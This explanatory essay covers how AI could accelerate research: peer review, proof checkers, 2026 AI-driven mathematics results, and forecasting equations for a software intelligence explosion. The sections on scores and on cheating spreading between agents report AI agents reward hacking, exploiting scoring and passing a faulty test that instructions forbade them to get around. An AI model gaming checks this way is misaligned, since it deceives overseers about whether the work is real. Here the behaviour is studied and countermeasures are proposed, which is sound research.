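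OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought this AI labour was worth more than other uses of those chips. But the share may have started out tiny, and even a company that badly needed computing power for experiments would devote some of it to a newly useful kind of labour.

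Forecasters still have no reliable value for σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a mathematical model, acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow AI progress, but leaves this out of its calculations.

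## Checking results and choosing what to work on

When experiments use scarce computing power or laboratory time, somebody has to decide which ideas to test and whether to believe the results. Scientists make these decisions collectively, through peer review, attempts to repeat experiments, funding committees and one another's reputations. AI systems that replaced the scientists would still need some way to make these decisions.

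### Why science has no central planner

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained why nobody could run science from the centre. He imagined a group of helpers assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each worked alone on a share of the pieces, they would get almost nowhere, because few pieces in any share would fit together. They would do best working in sight of each other, so that whenever one placed a piece, the others could see which steps it made possible. A supervisor who gave all the orders would reduce the group's ability to that of one person.

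Polanyi argued that scientists adjust to each other's published results. Nobody can judge more than a small part of science, but each scientist can judge the neighbouring specialties, whose members can judge their own neighbours. These overlapping judgements keep standards roughly equal across distant fields, and so help direct money and jobs towards the most promising work.

Some of this reasoning depends on the limits of human minds. A model that has read most of the literature might be able to judge every field, which would make central planning easier. But Polanyi also pointed out that each result changes what is worth trying next, and nobody can know a result in advance, however much they have read. An AI coordinator would have to revise its plan constantly as results came in. Software might be able to do that, unlike a committee that meets twice a year.

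### How the same institutions slow science down

Polanyi accepted that journals must reject some papers just because their conclusions look implausible, since cranks and frauds would otherwise swamp the journals. This filter sometimes blocks correct ideas. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but he received a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. Bisht and colleagues argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding too, because it contradicted everything in the training data.

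Planck thought a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 elite life scientists, out of almost 13,000, who had died while still active in research, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while articles by everyone else increased by more than 8%. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had edited journals or sat on grant panels shortly before they died, so most probably hadn't blocked rivals directly. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. This supports a milder claim than Planck's, because the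 study measured who entered a field rather than whether anyone changed their mind.

Choosing between projects also takes a lot of work. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's main medical research funder in 2012, and estimated that the year's 3,727 proposals took 550 working years to prepare. Only about one in five succeeded, so more than 400 of those years went into rejected proposals. Writing a proposal can improve the research plan, so not all of that time was wasted.

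An AI company could avoid most of these problems. It can assign computing power to an agent without asking for a proposal, and replace a model that keeps relying on old ideas. But if all its agents run on one model, there may be no outsiders with different ideas to take over.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics and parts of computer science, software can decide whether a result is correct. To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. A small core program does the final check, so readers need to trust only that program, not the author or any AI that helped. They also need to make sure that the formal theorem means what the author says it means.

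The Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, shows what formal checking adds to peer review. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that software could check it. This removed the remaining doubt, but the team didn't finish until 2014. AI systems can now do much of this rewriting, which makes formal checking practical for far more results.

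Bisht and colleagues note that a proof checker either accepts a proof or returns a detailed error report within seconds, so an AI can learn from thousands of failed attempts in a day. For this reason, they don't dispute claims that AI can do autonomous research in fields with such checkers. But a proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving, so someone still has to choose the questions.

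### When a score replaces the result

Outside these fields, developers often measure research by a score that stands in for what they want. A system that raises the score without achieving the real goal is reward hacking. People do something similar when they write papers to collect citations, but an AI can search for weaknesses in a measure much faster and more thoroughly than people can.

In Anthropic's experiment with nine automated researchers, the agents exploited the scoring in ways no one on the human team had predicted. When the human researchers fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting how often the agents could submit answers for scoring helped only when the limit was severe, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. On the mathematics and coding tasks, some shortcuts also worked on separate, harder test questions that should have exposed them.

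Wen and colleagues concluded that designing good measures of success is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of research. Training can make the problem worse. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue whatever score it can see at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task that are unfamiliar to it.

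### How cheating spreads between agents

Polanyi's helpers worked well because they could see each other's progress. Agents that share their work can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

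In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The table gives results from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
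| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. The rejected code showed them a way to pass a test that honest work could not pass. Peer review in science is less prone to this problem because journals don't usually publish the papers they reject.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

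Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and the record did not mark anything as accepted. One agent in each network was put there to cheat. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when they gave warnings, it stayed at 12%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

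Agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A company can therefore remove much of the effect by restarting its agents, which it can't do with a human research group.

These experiments made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest solution could pass. Most also used a single model, and models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The results show that a team of agents can behave much worse than one agent tested alone, but not how often this happens in real research.

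### AI research cut off from the world

AI systems that improve themselves by pursuing scores might become excellent at their own tests without becoming more useful. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this would happen to AI systems doing research in a data centre with little contact with the rest of the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

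Reed claims that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programming is easy to practise because the internet contains enormous amounts of code. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself, so learning more from each example would not help.

Reed thinks simulations would not solve this, because an AI can't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar task is accurate. Some of the necessary information also does not exist until people respond to a product or a proposal. He takes this point from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets reveal knowledge that no planner has. It resembles Polanyi's point that each piece of the puzzle changes what can come next.

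Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, as evidence that tests can mislead. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. If this happens in programming, where tests are relatively good, a test of political or business skill would probably be much less reliable.

One reply is that an AI could learn so quickly that it would need very little practice once it left the data centre. Reed answers that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Reed's argument is a reason for doubt but not a proof, because what works on games and programs might also work elsewhere, as Cotra suggested to Narayanan.

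A reader of Reed's essay objected that a model's ability to generalise can improve suddenly after long training, and nobody knows how much data this takes. The reader also expected companies to keep introducing AI in industries where this is easy, which would supply more data. AI companies are far from isolated, since their customers use the models for all sorts of work. The limit would then be how fast useful feedback arrives from them.

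Reed's argument is weakest for AI research. A company can train a new model, use it for its own programming, and see whether the work goes better. Reed accepts that programming is an exception. So even if he is right, AI could improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and AI research while remaining much weaker at tasks that depend on people's reactions.

### Research taste

Research also requires taste, or skill at choosing questions and experiments, which is hard to teach from books. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found in *Scientific Elite* (1977) that 48 of 92 American Nobel laureates had worked under an older laureate. They told her they had learned standards and a feeling for good problems more than facts. But laureates also attract and choose the most promising students, so we can't tell how much of the students' later success came from the teaching.

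Some of this skill is unwritten, like much laboratory know-how, so it may be missing from an AI's training data. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models worked on simulated discovery tasks. The models could extend known results but consistently failed to detect evidence that they should abandon a hypothesis.

An AI may be able to learn part of research taste from the outcomes of past research. Jiaxin Wen, who later co-led Anthropic's experiment, tested this with Si and other colleagues in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Models had to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on standard tests. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up papers was right 77% of the time. On a set of ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts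 were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Models without this training also did no better than chance.

This is a narrow kind of taste, because other people had already thought of both ideas and decided to test them. Coming up with good ideas may be harder. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. After the work was done, reviewers' ratings fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Models have improved greatly since then, but the agents that tackled two unpublished papers in 2026 still chose poorly motivated experiments.

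Perhaps AI researchers need less taste than human researchers do. Wen and colleagues suggest that if we judge taste only by results, trying many different ideas may work as well. Each training run in their experiment took less than two hours. At that speed, if one idea in twenty works, an agent can test all twenty in under two days. If each test takes six months and the tests must run one after another, it takes ten years. Taste therefore matters most where experiments are slow or expensive.

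Developers may also steer AI towards questions with convenient data and clear scores. In a 2026 study of 41.3 million papers, reported by Bisht and colleagues, Hao and others found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. More productive scientists may be more likely to use AI, so AI may not account for all of the extra papers. The study also found that AI adoption reduced the range of topics scientists studied by 4.6%, a small drop that fits the worry that problems with little data will get less attention.

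### arXiv's limit on submissions

Many scientists post their papers on arXiv, a website where volunteers check submissions briefly but do not review them in full. Monthly submissions roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support requests, or about one for every four or five papers.

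On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and that AI had put this limit in doubt. She called the cap a stopgap to give arXiv time to improve its tools and procedures. According to The Decoder, arXiv had already begun requiring computer science review articles and position papers to be peer reviewed elsewhere first.

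The cap did not immediately reduce the total number of submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large teams can easily get around the limit by taking turns submitting, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

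Avasthi (2026) objected that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time people have to check it, rather than on how much science is being done. She accepted that arXiv is under pressure, since submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. The number of papers is a poor measure of progress, and some of the extra ones may be worthless. But arXiv's volunteers still have to spend time on a worthless paper to find out that it is worthless.

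The fixed-share calculation applies here too. If checking takes a tenth of the effort in a field and AI reduces the rest to almost nothing, output can rise at most tenfold while people do all the checking. To exceed that limit, researchers must let AI do some of the checking or accept unchecked results.

### When AI would still need institutions

A superhuman AI that worked only on problems with quick, reliable checks would need little beyond a shared library of proven results. It would not need peer review, and its agents' reputations would not matter. In medicine or economics, where a check may take years, it would need a way to decide which results to rely on in the meantime. A record of which agents and methods had been right before would help. Scientists use reputation largely for this purpose.

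It would also need checkers that don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. Three reviewers who make mistakes independently will all miss it only 0.8% of the time, but three copies of one model with identical blind spots will all miss it 20% of the time. Human reviewers are never fully independent, but they have different training and experience. An AI company would have to create such differences deliberately, by using models with different training or running new experiments.

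Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and letting honest agents give warnings before that decision. Vaid also suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse the decision. Science has rough equivalents in replication, peer review and the retraction of faulty papers. Agents could do all of this much faster than people do, at least where the tests themselves are fast.

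People may also want to check the results. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding their agents' ideas than they would have needed to invent them. They expect understanding to take longer if developers reward AI systems only for results, and suggest also training the systems to explain their work clearly. Anthropic notes that current institutions assume human-speed oversight is good enough, and expects some to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. Such an institution would not have to wait for human reviewers, but people would need another way to check its judgements.

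## Mathematics, where little waits on experiments

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that mathematics is limited only by the speed of thought. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, and with proof checkers they can now avoid much of the wait for referees. If physical delays are a major reason research is slow, AI should speed up mathematics sooner and more than other fields. In 2026 it did, though the hardest problem took millions of dollars' worth of computing.

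### How 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a blowup can happen.

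OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. A model they were still training had just become much better at mathematics, so they set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Two of the four versions of the official Navier–Stokes problem require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and the other two require a proof that it can break down. OpenAI gave the opposing versions to separate groups.

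Other agents worked on easier problems. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and proved that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force acting on it. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other problems, gave them the Euler proof, and switched to a better version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them.

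On September 5, a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, which would take a mathematician working 2,000 hours a year 440 years. The true total is lower because many agents joined partway through, and an hour of an agent's work may achieve more or less than an hour of a person's. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

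Like scientists, the agents mostly worked without talking to each other and relied on summaries of other groups' findings. Their work on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If each message went to one recipient, more than 94% of the possible pairs of agents never exchanged a message.

Like a scientific community, the separate groups also pursued rival approaches before comparing results, which Zollman's simulations suggest is wise on hard problems. But no scientific community could move thousands of members to a new problem within days and have them all arrive already trained and knowing the latest result. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of large and small groups working from the same prompt, so we can't use it to tell whether 1,000 agents would have found the proof too, or to estimate the duplication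 parameter λ.

### The human method and the dispute over credit

Much of the method came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were looking for a blowup by simulating a promising flow on a computer, then proving that the errors in the simulation did not matter. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa began to develop a way to build a flow without computers, from infinitely many layers that are each well behaved on their own. As Tao (2026) explained, the larger motions amplify small ripples until the ripples dominate, and then the process repeats with still smaller ripples.

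By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to make a version of the Euler equations blow up, but only with an outside force too irregular for the prize problem. The missing step was to do it with a smooth force.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took this step for the Euler equations with help from several companies' models. They advanced slowly for most of a year, but by August 22 they had a computer-checked proof. They announced it on the night of September 7, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had wanted more time to write it up, but OpenAI had heard about their progress.

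Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had started its project after hearing about theirs. He found it suspicious that its proof also used a smooth outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route and doubted that a model would choose it within days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts. He said he did not know whether the company had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

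OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI pointed out that the two proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result needs no outside force. It recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

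Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they can't inspect the model's training data. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the agents depended on people for more than instructions. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published most of the method, and a rumour that somebody had succeeded prompted the attempt. Two teams also found the missing step within weeks of each other, which resembles the simultaneous discoveries that Merton studied. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If they decide they can't, both people and AI systems may take longer to learn of new ideas.

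On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This time they used a more familiar method. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they calculated an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one exists close to it. They used AI heavily and had the proof checked in Lean. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force, a result OpenAI's agents had proved in September.

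### Hundreds of results from single agents

Many other problems needed no large group. In July Alpöge had used Fable 5, a publicly available Claude model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). On October 6 OpenAI released more than 370 results at once, and it told reporters that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

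OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, 370 results would take one such system about 46 days. This presumably leaves out the computing used on problems the model failed to solve.

These agents worked more like a strong researcher who knows every field. They had no colleagues to keep informed and could change specialties without years of study. The October results come close to the thought experiment of handing a project to a different kind of researcher, because the problems had not changed and needed no laboratory. Some of the problems had been open for decades, so much of the delay must have come from the limits of human researchers, such as how few experts could work on each problem and how long they could spend on it.

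The best-known October result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture states that for a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximate solution is extremely hard to find. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and unexplained appeals to earlier work. But she said the proof uses a completely new code, a way of representing information, instead of either of the standard ones. This is some evidence that the model did more than recombine known methods, though she had been reading the proof for only a day.

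Human experts were still making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof.

Matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, has a longer record for comparison. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers reduced it to about 2.37. One of the October results lowered it to 2.25 with a completely different approach. Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that on November 24 OpenAI proved no method can have a lower exponent. He had not expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer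 science.

This record supports both sides of the dispute between Chollet and Yudkowsky. Human progress had slowed while a large improvement was still available, so the slowdown did not mean that the problem was almost exhausted. But now no researcher, however intelligent, can lower the exponent any further.

Other results are smaller improvements than their headlines suggest. One broke a barrier from the 1960s on the time it takes to multiply whole numbers, but only by replacing a factor of log n with log n to the power of about 0.9999999999999. The saving is far too small to notice in practice. So counting solved problems, like counting papers, measures progress only roughly.

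### Who did what in November's algorithms

On November 24 OpenAI also released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an efficient algorithm for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints) whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges always connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Gil Kalai, 2026) discusses the disproof, which Lean has checked.

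People took a more visible part in a result on minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the least total weight that connect all the points in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found an algorithm that uses no randomness and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. This nearly reversed the usual division of labour between a researcher and an assistant.

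The same post describes a case of rival companies duplicating work. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that certain formulas have no short method of calculation. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Both proofs give a lower bound on the length of the calculation, and Anthropic's bound is stronger. OpenAI's proof still has some use because it offers another route to the result.

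### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. In August 2026 a research version of Claude failed to prove it but, as Anthropic explained, made an advance on a related problem along the way. The attempt involved about 650 failed ideas and 60 sub-agents, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. The magazine also wrote that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

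Three months later, on November 20, Alpöge wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions.

Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Their work was closer to a partnership between two researchers than to a single prompt or a large search.

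The proof also drew on a great deal of human mathematics. Tao wrote that, on a very early analysis, it seemed to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). That would be a lot for one person to learn.

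Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, which took only a day to check, whereas the referees of Hales's Kepler proof had needed years. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community and the volunteers who develop Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, certified that the classical hypothesis was proved. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted it.

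Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost fourteen years to read at 50 pages a day.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

When OpenAI released its October results, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs. Understanding a proof matters because its ideas often help with other problems. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil that problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters can already predict most flows well enough without a solution, so much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it.

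An AI might be able to build on its results before people understand them. OpenAI's agents received the Euler proof as a starting point for Navier–Stokes before anyone outside the company had seen it. If this works generally, AI research could continue at its own pace while human understanding falls further behind. But an AI, too, might struggle to build on a 17-million-line proof until somebody extracts the main ideas. A model could help with that, as Astra helped Moshkovitz find her way through the Unique Games proof.

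In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Those games have fixed rules and a fixed goal, whereas mathematicians also decide which questions are interesting and invent the concepts needed to ask them. In nearly all the cases here, people had posed the question long before an AI answered it.

### Failures and the choice of problems

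Published successes don't show how often AI fails. In August 2026 OpenAI announced what it called "a selection of ten" results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI), and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If it had tried a hundred problems in all, each solution would have cost up to $20,000 including the failures, which would still be cheap, but the model would have failed nine times out of ten.

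In October, OpenAI released more information, including statistics on the number of problems attempted. About 170 billion of the September project's 300 billion output tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The agents solved none of the other Millennium problems, but this is weak evidence of what they could do, because OpenAI moved many agents to Navier–Stokes before they had finished.

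The choice of problems also favours AI. A famous conjecture is a precise question, often refined over decades, with many published partial results. Research also includes noticing that a question is worth asking, or finding that the original question was the wrong one. The published problems aren't a representative sample even of mathematics. Epoch AI, which built a test from Erdős's problems, warns that they don't cover the whole field.

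Progress may also have been faster in the first months than it will be later. If models first solve the problems that suit them best, the remaining ones will be harder for them, just as easy discoveries run out in Chollet's simulation. Better models could make up for this, as they did between August and November on the Riemann hypothesis. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test one model on a fixed set of problems and count its failures.

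First Proof, a test from February 2026, came closer to this than most announcements have. Outside experts set ten research problems from their own specialties, some of which had taken them years to solve. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten. The company did not choose the problems, and it published its attempts, so other mathematicians could examine the failures as well as the successes.

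## Forecasts built on equations from the study of science

The problems AI has solved show what it can do, but not whether progress would speed up once AI did most AI research. To estimate that, forecasters usually apply the equation economists use for the production of ideas, with parameters measured mostly on human research.

### Replacing researchers with computing power

When AI systems do the research, research effort is computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it, A. Substituting C × A for L in the equation gives:

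dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the stock of computers is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. When λ is greater than β, its exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as efficiency improves. When the two are equal, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. When λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as efficiency improves.

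Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if β = 0.4 | Months if β = 0.8 |
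|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Sixth | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Eleventh | 1.5 | 24.0 |
| First ten together | 35 | 121 |

Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as efficient. This takes just under three years if β is 0.4 and about ten years if it is 0.8. In the faster case, the equation then predicts infinitely many more doublings within the next year. No real system could do that, so the equation must stop being accurate before that year ends.

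Many forecasters express the condition for acceleration as λ/β above 1. The ratio is 1.5 in the faster case and 0.75 in the slower one. This ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly progress speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, the ratio would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 93% as long as the last instead of 87%.

### Estimates from chess programs and other software

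As with chips and corn, growth rates give a rough estimate of the ratio. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.27. This method works only if both have grown steadily, and it can't estimate λ and β separately.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tried to estimate λ and β separately. They explain that when effort and technology both grow exponentially, a high λ with a high β fits the data as well as a low λ with a low β. The American figures, from Bloom and colleagues, cover 67 years but rise so closely together that they are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. Erdil and his co-authors could not even rule out a λ of 0, which would mean extra researchers made no difference.

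They had better data for Stockfish, a free chess program. They used 255 measurements of its playing strength to work out how much less computing each version needed to play as well as earlier ones. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project's shared testing platform completed each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, a ratio of 0.83. If Stockfish had done its own research, each doubling of its efficiency would have taken about 6% longer than the last.

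The standard error of the ratio is 0.15, so the data are also consistent with a ratio slightly above 1. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as high. This λ also describes the benefit of running more tests, not of employing more people, so we may learn little from it about communication or training.

For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject.

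| Field | Period | λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

With so little data, the results depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions. Three of the four ranges include values above and below 1. For image recognition, the range for λ alone runs from 0.3 to 6.

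Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used these estimates to judge the ratio for AI software as a whole. It gave the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, then adjusted the figure upward because the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, and mostly leave out new abilities. Accounting for each omission might double the ratio. The resulting guess was between 1 and 4.

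The report then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past improvements while their computing power was growing rapidly. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they rest on judgement, and each is large enough to move the ratio across the threshold. The final range runs from half the threshold to twice it, so it doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

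### From the equation to a forecast

Even progress that slows down can be fast at first. Forethought considers a company whose AI has just taken over all its research and takes a month to double in efficiency for the first time. If the ratio is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the AI still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. If the ratio is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

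These examples ignore duplicated work by setting λ to 1. A lower λ with the same ratio would make the pace change more gradually in both cases. The one-month starting point is also a guess. Forethought estimated that efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and that millions of AI researchers might shorten this to a month or two.

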